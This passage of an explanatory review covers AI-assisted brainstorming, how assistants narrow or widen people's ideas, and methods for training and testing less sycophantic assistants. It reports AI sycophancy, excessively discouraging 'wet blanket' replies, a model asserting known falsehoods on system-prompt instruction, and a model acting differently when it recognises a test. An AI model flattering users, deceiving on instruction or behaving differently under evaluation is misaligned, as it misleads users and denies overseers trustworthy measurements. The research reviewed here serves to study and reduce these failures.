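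The researchers used 18 downloadable models to generate 50 answers to each of 1,000 open-ended requests. They then trained a small program, called a router, to predict which model would give the best set of answers to a request. They used 70% of the requests for training, and the table shows the results on a held-out 20%.

| Choice of model | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality | Coverage |
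|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |
| Best single model | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| Router | 38.1 | 3.6 | 26.3% |
| Best model for each request, chosen with hindsight | 38.8 | 4.5 | 33.0% |

The best single model, OLMo 2 with a billion parameters, was one of the smallest. It gave many different answers, but their quality was rather low. The router gave about four fewer distinct answers, but they were better. Its gain is small compared with what choosing models in hindsight could achieve, and this version of the router was not significantly better than the best single model on a second collection of requests. Another program judged the quality, so the scores may also reflect a preference for familiar answers.

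Two methods from autumn 2026 use reinforcement learning to change the models themselves, which a router leaves unchanged. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which trains a model to respond to special tokens that each select a different mode of answering. A developer could then request another mode instead of relying on chance. *PRISM* (2026) also lets the developer control which kinds of answer the model samples. In mathematics and programming, it preserved variety during training, whereas a standard starting point led to collapse.

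In subjects like mathematics, variety helps training because a model that repeats one failed approach has nothing new to learn from. A program can also check whether an unusual solution works, but it can't check whether a toy idea is good, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that the same training would produce better toy ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much diversity gives random, unhelpful answers, while too little gives repetitive ones.

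### Why a varied list can still make users alike

Suppose an assistant gives the toy designer five quite different ideas: a castle, a balancing game, a marble run, a puppet theatre and a weather station. This widens her own range. But if the assistant gives a hundred designers the same list and each picks one idea, they will have at most five ideas between them. If 60 pick the castle and the rest split evenly among the other four, the effective number of ideas is 2.5, the same as for the ten designers with six castles.

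If the assistant instead draws five ideas for each designer from a stock of 50, and each designer picks one at random, the effective number is about 34. Each list is as long as before, and no designer could tell from her own list which system she was using.

In the product study, Terwiesch and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in separate sessions that each produced a single idea, which is roughly what happens when many people ask the same question and take the first answer. Diversity was 0.452, compared with 0.679 when the model wrote its ideas in batches of 100 and could avoid repeating itself.

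Longer lists may do little to stop different users from ending up with similar ideas, judging by Doshi and Hauser's study, which offered some writers five story ideas instead of one. Verbalized sampling has the same weakness if people just pick their favourite from the list. A program that picks one answer at random from each list would give users more varied ideas, but few people would want an assistant to choose for them. Repulsion doesn't solve the problem either if it moves everyone who types the same request away from the same centre in much the same direction.

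Different users need different starting points. The persona sessions come close to this, since each of the 20 sessions could have been a separate user with her own randomly drawn persona. A developer could assign personas or constraints this way without asking users to do anything. A single user can't arrange this because she doesn't know what the others received, but she can begin with something of her own, such as a problem she has noticed or the balancing game she had half thought of. Writing up the result herself should also help, because Nguyen and colleagues found that answers grew more alike when people supplied the ideas and the model did the writing.

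## Conversations designed to make people think first and reconsider

If the toy designer describes her balancing game before the chatbot mentions a castle, the conversation changes even though the model stays the same. Most research tools don't let her contribute ideas first. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covers 61 studies, and in 46 of them the model produced all the ideas without human input at that stage. Other researchers have kept the model fixed and varied when people get its help, how complete that help is and whether the model objects to their ideas.

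### Writing down one's own ideas first

The simplest change is to delay access to the assistant. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for points to support a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of illness. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The other half had to write at least three points of their own before they could use it.

The final points of people who started alone overlapped less with GPT-4's wording (0.65 against 0.90 on the study's measure). Some of that difference is automatic, because people can't copy suggestions they haven't seen. Those who started alone also wrote more points (an average of 5.6 against 3.9), but that difference could be due to chance. Each person's list was about equally varied in both groups. So thinking first kept people's own ideas on the list, but the study doesn't show that it broadened their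 range of ideas.

It also protected people's confidence in their own creativity. That confidence fell during the task among people who had GPT-4 from the start and held steady among the others. One person who had it from the start wrote that the AI's speed made it feel as if there was "no point in putting in the thought".

Delaying AI help has a downside when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people play city councillors deciding whether to accept a polluting company's settlement offer. Participants had seven documents that varied in reliability, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and judging the documents. A GPT-4o chatbot was available at different times.

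| When people had the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Final third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

People given 10 minutes did clearly better if they had the chatbot from the start than if they got it at the end. With 30 minutes, the ranking reversed, but no two groups differed significantly. The evidence is firmer that extra time helped people who began alone far more than people who began with the chatbot. The early-access and late-access groups had the chatbot for the same length of time, so the difference between them comes from when they had it.

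With 30 minutes instead of 10, people who began alone found more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them, while people who began with the chatbot found almost no more. This looks much like fixation.

Thinking alone tended to produce one-sided arguments. Among people with 30 minutes, those who never had the chatbot made about as many arguments as those who got it late, but the averages imply that only about 0.4 arguments per essay supported the less favoured side, compared with about 0.9 for those with late access. Eight people who had argued only against the deal added about two arguments each in its favour once they could ask the chatbot.

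The task was to write an essay from supplied documents, so the results are indirect evidence about inventing toys. They suggest that a designer with ten minutes before a meeting should ask the AI right away, while one with a free afternoon should work alone first and then ask it what she has missed.

Teams seem to prefer something similar. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops in which 54 people listed the possible effects of an AI product. AI help improved the results for a companion chatbot but did little for a system that allocates donated kidneys, where expertise matters more. Participants used the AI less while producing ideas than while sorting them and choosing remedies, and they preferred to start the interaction themselves. The researchers advise that early on an AI should offer hints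 rather than solutions, and contribute only when people are stuck or have run out of ideas.

### Which human contributions last

A person's idea can disappear if a model does all the later work. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tracked this with chains of contributors. One contributor planned a short story and another wrote it. Then, in each of two rounds, one contributor reviewed the story and another revised it. Some chains used only people, some used only GPT-4 Turbo, and in the rest people took a single role and the model did everything else. The study used 427 story versions from 333 people and the model.

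Stories written by the model alone scored higher for creativity than stories written by people alone (5.1 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale), but they varied far less from one another (0.19 against 0.53, where higher means more varied). The table shows how varied the final stories were when people took only one role.

| Role people took | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
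| Writing the first draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Reviewing added almost nothing in these chains. The model's revisions often didn't reflect the reviewers' comments, and the final stories were no more varied than those no person had touched. This should worry anyone who asks a chatbot for a draft and then tells it what to change, since they are doing the reviewers' job. Reviewers also enjoyed the work less than people who wrote drafts.

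A human plan and a human draft gave the first versions about equal variety, but more of the plan's variety survived, probably because of how the model revises. In the chains without people, it mostly reworded and elaborated what was there, whereas human contributors more often cut an element or changed its role in the story. Rewording keeps the plot but smooths away the writer's individual style.

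Li, Hu and colleagues recommend having the person do the planning because this added variety while keeping creativity at the model's level. They say revising added more variety but somewhat reduced creativity. Their evidence is strong on variety but weak on creativity. Final stories averaged 4.5 for creativity with human revisers and 5.3 with human reviewers, but no difference among the four roles was statistically significant, and each role had only 22 to 24 complete chains. The model was also old by 2026, and a newer one might follow a reviewer's comments more faithfully.

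Nobody in the mixed chains both planned and revised. The obvious approach for a single user is to do both. She could decide what the story or toy is about, let the model develop it and then make the final changes herself. Terwiesch and colleagues favour a similar division for products, in which people identify the problem and the AI explores solutions.

### Questions instead of a rewrite

Once someone has an idea, an assistant can rewrite it, suggest additions or ask about it. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared these approaches using GPT-4.1. They asked 486 people in Britain to think of a new use for part of a car, such as its cameras or speakers. In the three guided versions, people first had to write an idea of their own. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the resulting ideas.

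| Help | Quality | Diversity across people | Feeling that the idea is one's own (1 to 7) | Mental effort (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.1 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 5.0 | 50 |
| Rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.0 | 41 |
| Suggests changes | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.2 | 58 |
| Asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.7 | 60 |

Only rewriting and questioning reliably improved quality over no help. Rewriting took the least effort but produced the least varied ideas. In a sample of 20 conversations, 90% of people accepted the rewrite without developing it further. Questions led people to do more of the work. One person wanted to use a car's cameras for video calls. When the chatbot mentioned that the cameras could see in low light and infrared, the person turned the idea into a system for spotting threats.

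The questioning version first presented alternatives, using facts about cars and analogies from other fields. After the person had chosen one, it asked how the idea would work. Because it did both, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the questions themselves.

A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for university students, confirmed the improvement in quality. The results for variety were less consistent. Questions again produced more varied ideas than a single rewrite, but this time they produced less varied ideas than the ordinary chatbot. Suggestions, which had done poorly the first time, did much better. Maier and colleagues say the second experiment replicated all the key findings, which overstates how well the variety results held up. Asking questions seems to reliably improve an idea while leaving its owner in charge of it, but is less reliable at making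 different people's ideas differ.

### Help that is harder to use

Some researchers have tried to make people think by making the AI's output worse. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) had six designers use GPT-4o to devise products that support students. GPT-4o first showed them complete ideas as usual, then hid every second word, then displayed the words slowly one at a time, and finally described its ideas only in cryptic metaphors.

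Several designers made use of the obstacles by picking keywords out of the broken text or thinking up their own ideas during the delay. One came up with a maze game from a metaphor about a labyrinth. Another liked the metaphors because "it didn't give me the answer, so I had to make it."

Two of the six designers disliked it. One said, "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on", and kept asking the tool for something more concrete. The other gave up on the metaphors, saying, "This is where I would tap out". The metaphors always came last, so that designer may just have been tired.

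The designer who wanted to move on had copied the model's ideas word for word when the text was complete, so people who rely most on an assistant may be the least willing to put up with incomplete output. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend explaining why the output is incomplete and letting people switch the feature off, though the people it is meant for would probably be the first to do so. The study had six participants, which is enough to describe reactions to friction but not to show that friction leads to better ideas.

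Requiring users to contribute something is a more sensible kind of friction, because their effort goes into thinking instead of decoding damaged text. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that do this. ArtBot discusses paintings, and might ask whether someone's interpretation changes on learning that the artist worked during a revolution. Privy helps developers look for privacy risks in a planned AI product, and phrases its suggested fixes as questions. In both, users must write down their own thoughts before they get more help.

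Thirteen people tried ArtBot and twelve tried the AI version of Privy. Many paused to work out what they thought, and some said the questions raised things they hadn't considered. Others were mildly frustrated. They wanted a curator's explanation of the painting or a finished privacy review, and didn't see why they had to answer questions when the system seemed to have the answer already. People who knew the subject well sometimes found the questions condescending, while beginners sometimes deferred too much to the system. A few sceptics put off using the AI for so long that they missed features meant to show them what they had overlooked. These observations come from small trials, and von Davier and colleagues only speculate that generic questions such as "Why?" would have worked less well.

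### Assigning someone to disagree

Long before chatbots, organisations were appointing devil's advocates to counter easy agreement by arguing against whatever the group favoured. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people playing this part with people who sincerely disagreed, and found that sincere dissent stimulated the rest of the group's thinking more. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, add that people find it hard to argue convincingly for something they don't believe, and that colleagues may come to dislike them for trying.

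A chatbot can play devil's advocate without the social risk a person would face. Han and Martelaro report that Chiang and colleagues gave an AI devil's advocate to groups making predictions about risk. The groups examined the information more carefully and, under the right conditions, made better decisions. This result may not apply to design work, because designs, unlike these predictions, have no correct answers.

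Han and Martelaro tested a similar agent with 45 design students, who planned a new version of a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After 20 to 30 minutes of work, a third of the students reviewed their own plans, and another third read a guide to thinking about people who might object. The rest used an agent running on GPT-4.1, which raised four objections in the voices of people the website would affect, then four more after the student responded. The researchers made the agent's tone adversarial. All the students then had 15 to 25 minutes to change their plans.

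| Changes to the plans | Own review | Written guide | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas added, per student | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Ideas edited, per student | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Ideas deleted, whole group | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Students left to themselves added ideas but rarely changed the ones they had, while those who met objections went back and revised theirs. One had planned for software to merge duplicate reports automatically. The agent objected that residents might feel their effort had been wasted, so the student decided to add those residents' names to the existing report instead. Another deleted two features that favoured the most active users after the agent warned that the site could become a popularity contest.

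The agent's advantage over the written guide is much less certain. Han and Martelaro say that the agent's users added and deleted more ideas than those with the guide, but the difference in additions could easily be chance, and the difference in deletions, four against three, is negligible. The agent did raise concerns that neither of the other groups thought of. Still, a person without such an agent could probably get much of the effect from a page of good questions.

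We also don't know whether the edits made the plans better, since the study reports no outside ratings of them. Students with the agent rated their own plans slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Some felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested", and that confidence is a risk when a model has invented all the objectors.

The objections weren't easy to dismiss, even though the students knew they were artificial. One student said, "it's just so hard not to think about these points". But the students could mark parts of their plan as closed to further criticism, and 11 of the 15 protected an idea this way. Several of these ideas were plans to use AI or a chatbot. The option gives users control, which professional designers had asked for in interviews, but it also lets them shield a favourite idea from the criticism it most needs.

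### When to criticise

Osborn's rules for brainstorming told people to hold back criticism while they were producing ideas. The argument for this is that a new idea's faults are often visible before its merits. When the designer's balancing game was little more than a brick, a fan and a sense that one could be the other's opponent, a competent critic could easily have ended it.

The website study offers some support for this. Students with the written guide added significantly fewer ideas than those who reviewed their own work. One student with the guide had new ideas but kept wondering whether the people affected would approve, and said "that question brought all those ideas down". A student who used the agent said it criticised every aspect of the design and made the earlier work feel worthless.

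The human evidence doesn't all favour the rule. In 2004, Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in the United States and France that were told either to debate and even criticise one another's ideas or to follow the usual ban on criticism. The debating groups generally did better. Criticism may do less harm to people who can answer back and who expect everyone's ideas to be treated the same way than to a lone user facing eight objections from a machine.

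A sensible compromise is for the AI to begin with questions and alternatives, and to judge ideas only once the person has several and needs to choose. Questions improved people's ideas in both of Maier and colleagues' experiments. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, varied examples helped more than direct contradiction, and they don't require anyone to attack an idea. Herrmann (2025), in *AI as a Sparring Partner*, likewise proposes alternating between producing and criticising ideas, at a level that is neither overwhelming nor too easy for the person.

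Waiting to criticise also has a risk, because the designer may grow attached to her idea or close the chat first. Hall and Hart's participants felt they learned more from a chatbot that challenged them but liked it less, so if an assistant leaves the challenge until the end, many users may already have got what they came for. None of these experiments compared giving the same criticism early and late, so the best timing is still a matter of judgement. Serious hazards are an exception. If a toy could injure a child, the assistant should say so before someone spends an afternoon on it.

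In an invented version of the designer's conversation, she types the fan-and-brick task and the chatbot replies, "Before I suggest anything, what have you thought of so far? Rough is fine." She lists a windmill, a boat race and "something about balancing the brick, not sure what". The chatbot asks what would make a child want a second turn at the balancing game. She hadn't considered that, and decides each player could turn the fan up a notch before the other's go. The chatbot mentions that a real brick could hurt a child's feet if it fell, and asks what else could serve as the weight. Then it asks which other games get harder every round, and she adds two more ideas to her list.

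When she says she is ready to choose and likes the balancing game best, the chatbot gives its opinion. "I'd keep the duel, but I'm not convinced it works yet. A foam block is safe, but it may blow away at the lowest setting. I'd test that with a desk fan before you draw anything. If it fails, I'd go back to the boat race."

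## Training assistants to criticise usefully

A chatbot that raises doubts about the balancing game and suggests trying it with a desk fan is more useful than one that calls it brilliant. The toy designer could ask for candour in the prompt, but many people just type their question, so the candour of the response they get depends on how the developer trained the assistant.

### Rewarding the right objections

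If a developer rewarded a model for every objection, the model would learn to object to everything, and the designer would learn as little from its objections as from constant praise. The reward has to depend on whether each objection is justified, and even then the training can go wrong.

Suppose a developer collects 100 toy ideas that experts have marked weak or promising, and rewards a model each time its verdict matches theirs. The table uses invented figures to show how many rewards four models would earn.

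| How the model answers | Rewards if 70 ideas are weak | Rewards if 50 ideas are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every idea weak | 70 | 50 |
| Calls every idea promising | 30 | 50 |
| Judges each idea, right 60% of the time | 60 | 60 |
| Judges each idea, right 77% of the time | 77 | 77 |

When 70 of the 100 ideas are weak, the model that is right 60% of the time would earn more reward by calling every idea weak. It wrongly approves 28 of the 70 weak ideas and rightly approves 18 of the 30 promising ones, so even an idea it judges promising has a 61% chance of being weak. Rewarding accuracy would therefore train this model to criticise every idea, or to praise every idea if 70 of them were promising.

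An even mix of ideas removes both incentives, but only better judgement can raise that model's score above 60. Improving judgement is a separate problem, and researchers have made less progress on it than on the incentives.

### What developers ask for, and what their tests find

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines for how their models should behave. Since 2025, OpenAI has asked its assistant, in its Model Spec, not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. When someone wants a critique of their work, the assistant should act more like a firm sounding board than a source of praise. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome, though it may word them kindly. A written rule isn't enough by itself. OpenAI had already published its rule when it released the flattering GPT-4o update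 that it withdrew in April 2025.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit of Claude's behaviour. One model plays the users in about 4,100 test sessions, based on some 2,100 scenarios, and another scores the transcripts on several dozen traits. It scores nearly every transcript for nearly every trait, even where the trait had little chance of appearing. Anthropic therefore uses the scores mainly to compare models. They don't measure how often Claude would praise a weak idea for a toy.

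Claude has become less sycophantic by that kind of comparison. According to *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), an extract from a company post, the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and encouraging users' delusions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" again between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 4.6 had already flattered less than the other models in Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests.

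Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt told it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. A company selling a brainstorming app could write a system prompt telling the model to call every idea promising, and a model might well judge that harmless.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it examined the model's internal activations. In 43% of transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changes the model's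 behaviour, or in which direction. If a model flatters less when it suspects a test, the audit will underestimate how much it flatters in everyday use.

OpenAI's results are harder to compare. The alignment chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users, but none of the chapter's headings mentions sycophancy.

### Correcting the reward

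In the earlier invented example, raters slightly preferred flattering answers, which gave those answers a reward advantage of 0.24. Training then raised the share of flattering answers from 20% to about 74%.

A developer can counter this by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every flattering answer. The table continues the same example.

| Penalty | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
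| 0 | 74% |
| 0.12 | 45% |
| 0.24 | 20% |
| 0.36 | 7% |
| 0.48 | 2% |

A penalty of 0.24 exactly cancels the raters' bias. A penalty 50% larger cuts flattery to a third of its original rate, so a small mistake in estimating the bias has a large effect. The penalty must also apply only to undeserved praise. If it applied to every compliment, the model would stop telling people when they had a good idea, and the designer would lose information she needs to choose.

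The developer could instead correct the ratings before training on them, for example by asking people who don't know whose idea they are judging. That would keep politeness from affecting the ratings. It wouldn't help with faults the raters can't detect. Such faults were part of the problem when crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study preferred persuasive endorsements of a mistake.

### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

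Another approach is to show a model many cases in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the answer. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). They took statements already labelled in public datasets, such as a claim that a sentence expresses a positive feeling, and added to each an invented user who agreed or disagreed at random. They then fine-tuned the model to give the correct answer whatever the user thought.

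The researchers first removed from the training data any statement that the model got wrong when no user gave an opinion. Such examples can't teach the model that the user's opinion is irrelevant, because the model has no basis for predicting the correct answer. After this training, models repeated users' views less often on questions that weren't in the training data, including political questions with no correct answer.

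A developer could apply the method to toys by presenting the same toy castle as the user's own idea, as a rival's and as something the user dislikes, and rewarding the model for giving the same assessment each time. This would make the assessment independent of the user's feelings, but it wouldn't make it correct, because a model that called every toy brilliant would also be rewarded.

### Turning sycophancy down inside the model

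Researchers can also change a model's internal activations while it writes, without retraining it, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did with their direction for praise. A direction found by comparing just two sets of answers can capture much besides sycophancy, such as tone or length.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of a model's activations that rise steadily as an answer becomes more sycophantic. They had a model rewrite a neutral answer three times, making it more sycophantic each time, and then three times in the opposite direction, which gave them seven versions of each answer. The "neutral" versions already leaned towards sycophancy, as expected from a model that has gone through preference training.

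They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature represents a single concept. Their autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 features, with an average of 91 active at a time. They kept a feature only if its average never fell from one level to the next. The invented averages below illustrate why the middle levels matter.

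| Feature | Neutral | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.2 | No |

Someone who compared only the neutral answers with the most sycophantic ones would keep both features, since both rise by about the same amount. But feature B rises and falls erratically, so it probably tracks something in the text other than sycophancy.

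To reduce sycophancy, the researchers either set the chosen features to zero or pushed them in the opposite direction. The size of the push was the difference between a feature's average in the sycophantic answers and its average in the opposing ones. If feature A averaged 2.4 in the sycophantic answers and 0.4 in the opposing ones, they would subtract 2.0 from it.

Bohacek and colleagues report that the steered model was less sycophantic than the same model when it was told not to flatter or steered with either of two earlier methods. They measured sycophancy by how often answers validated the user, avoided being direct or accepted the user's framing of the question. An assistant that bluntly rejected every idea would score very well on this measure, so the result doesn't show that the steered model criticised the right ideas.

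The test also used a small model from 2024, and most of its prompts described a person and then asked a multiple-choice question. The method requires access to a model's activations, so a developer could use it in a product, but someone using an ordinary chatbot couldn't.

AI agents can now search for such remedies themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures, including sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Researchers could already measure all ten failures, so the result is encouraging for flattery, which several tests can score, but less so for good criticism. An agent that optimised a score like the one for the steered model might only find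 a more efficient way to make an assistant blunt.

### Models that look for evidence in their own favour

Even an assistant that doesn't try to please anyone could judge ideas badly if it looked only for evidence that fits its first impression. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a version of Wason's number puzzle. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model chose three numbers and learned whether they fitted a hidden rule.

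The researchers counted how often a model proposed numbers that its current guess ruled out. Models that used more of these tests tended to find the rule more often, but most used few. Letting a model write out its reasoning before answering raised its success rate but did not increase its use of these tests. With written reasoning, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41% of games, while the share of its proposals that tested against its guess fell from one in three to about one in eight.

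Two instructions that psychologists had developed for people helped models find the hidden rule. "Think in opposites" told the model to pick a property of its last triple and build a new one with the opposite property. "Dual goal" told it to look for two rules at once, the hidden one and the one that covered all the remaining triples, so a triple that didn't fit the hidden rule still helped it find the other. The table gives the average share of games in which models found the hidden rule.

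| | No added instruction | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models that reasoned first | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models that answered directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The improvement from 42% to 56% in Jhaveri and colleagues' summary is the average for only the models that reasoned first. Looking for two rules made the other models worse on average, perhaps because they had no space to keep track of both.

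The researchers also fine-tuned models on the behaviour that the instructions had produced, so that users wouldn't need to give the instructions themselves. The models then did better on a different puzzle about hidden causes and became better at correcting their own mistakes in mathematics. This suggests that a habit of looking for counterexamples can carry over to new subjects.

That habit suits the puzzle because the hidden rules are mostly broader than a model's first guess. The experiment also concerned the model's own guesses, not a user's. Still, a chatbot's suggestion of a castle is something like a guess that it may defend, and a developer could train it to look for successful toys that have nothing in common with castles before it gives an opinion.

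### The limit set by judgement

Better incentives can stop an assistant from hiding its opinion, but that opinion may still be unreliable. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time. The researchers estimate that a human would agree 77% of the time, so the labels themselves are far from certain.

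The 60% is also weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs would do that well about one time in 25, and the 60% was the best result among several models. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These models had become far better at mathematics and programming by then, so greater general ability doesn't seem to improve this kind of judgement.

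We don't know how far this applies to toys. A research proposal's value may take years to become clear and depends heavily on what other researchers do next, whereas customers can react to a toy within days. For startup plans, Csaszar and colleagues found that AI ratings correlated positively with those of experienced investors, which is better than chance. We also can't convert a score for choosing between pairs of proposals into an error rate for single ideas, because choosing between two good proposals is harder than choosing between a good one and a hopeless one.

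Assistants may be particularly poor at judging whether an idea is new. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. Most participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16-hour limit without it (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other). But the model overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work, and Anthropic calls it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". A designer who hears from an assistant that nobody has made a toy like hers should search the shops before she believes it.

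Pointing out a specific fault requires less judgement than picking the best idea. An assistant doesn't need good taste to notice that a falling brick could hurt a child, that a fan costs more than the toy's planned price or that a competitor already sells the same game. The designer can check each of these claims herself. With current models, developers would do better to reward criticism that users can verify than to reward confident verdicts.

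### Criticism that goes too far

A model can also learn to discourage people for no good reason. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising in tone, had become slightly more common. Anthropic doesn't say that one change caused the other, but penalising praise slightly too much could produce both.

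Measuring only flattery is not enough, because a model could get a perfect score on a measure such as SyPr by never praising anyone. Anthropic separately counts discouraging replies, which is a sensible safeguard because a model can't improve on both measures just by changing its tone.

Needless criticism probably does the most damage early on, because an idea dropped then never gets tested. If the chatbot talks a designer out of the balancing game on the first afternoon, nobody will learn whether it would have sold. Flattery may lead her to waste a month on a castle, but she will find out when nobody buys it.

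Users may also object to a colder assistant. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that people complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold. They blame this partly on developers giving everyone the same compliant helper. They suggest letting users choose a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to give a brief reason for each objection, and the user could overrule it.

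This would suit a designer who wants a packaging draft in the morning and a hard critique in the afternoon. But the default assistant would also need to be reasonably candid, because some people would never choose the coach.

### Approval now and benefit later

A developer that knows how to train a candid assistant may still earn more from an agreeable one, since users often prefer it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues list the commercial pressures, which include charging by use, targets for keeping customers and measures of satisfaction taken at the end of a chat, none of which track whether the advice was good.

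One proposed remedy is for every developer to offer at least one mode trained for people's long-term benefit. This mode would learn from delayed signals, such as whether users regretted a decision or made progress towards a goal. The proposal concerns relationships and difficult life choices, but feedback on product ideas can also please someone today without helping them later.

Delayed signals are scarce and noisy, which makes them hard to train on. Suppose 20% of toy ideas succeed after conversations with an ordinary assistant and 25% after conversations with a more critical one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a company would need to follow about 1,100 designers in each group until their toys sold or failed. The same designers could give a thumbs-up within seconds of each reply. Asking them a week later whether an objection had held up would be a workable compromise,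 since it doesn't require waiting for a product launch.

Regret is also a lopsided measure. Someone who launches a bad design knows she needed more criticism, but someone who abandons a good design because of unfair criticism doesn't know she has anything to regret. An assistant trained to minimise regret could therefore learn to talk people out of too many ideas. To correct for this, a developer would have to test some of the ideas the assistant advised people to drop.

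## Testing whether a brainstorming partner widens thinking

A developer who has trained an assistant to criticise still has to test whether it widens people's thinking. Users' ratings are easy to collect, but they can favour a less accurate assistant, as Naveed and Fain (2026) found in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user kept arguing for another answer. The version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the most agreeable version. In two further studies, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the default.

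A company that relied on these ratings would drop the accurate version. But the accuracy didn't measurably help users. People changed their opinions about equally often with every version, and the final emails were about equally good. Each study had roughly 50 people per version, so it could have missed moderate differences, and neither task asked for new ideas.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a model felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote without one. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

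Benchmarks that score one answer at a time miss some harms. If an assistant suggests the same toy castle to a thousand designers, a judge who reads each reply separately can't notice the repetition. These benchmarks also don't involve designers, so they can't detect when a designer stops looking for other ideas.

### What the existing instruments leave out

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) argue that sycophancy research neglects the people who receive the models' answers. They sorted earlier tests into five kinds, such as giving the model a user's biography or asking it "Are you sure?" None of the tests they reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. They recommend that researchers either measure this or use a narrower term, such as "agreeableness bias".

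Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) answer much of this criticism in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. They developed the scale with 877 people, who each read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else and rated statements about the chatbot from 1 to 5. The final scale has eight statements, which cover uncritical agreement ("Supported A's viewpoint"), obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery") and excitement. In two studies, chatbots told to flatter averaged about 4.0, and those told to challenge the user averaged 2.7 and 2.9.

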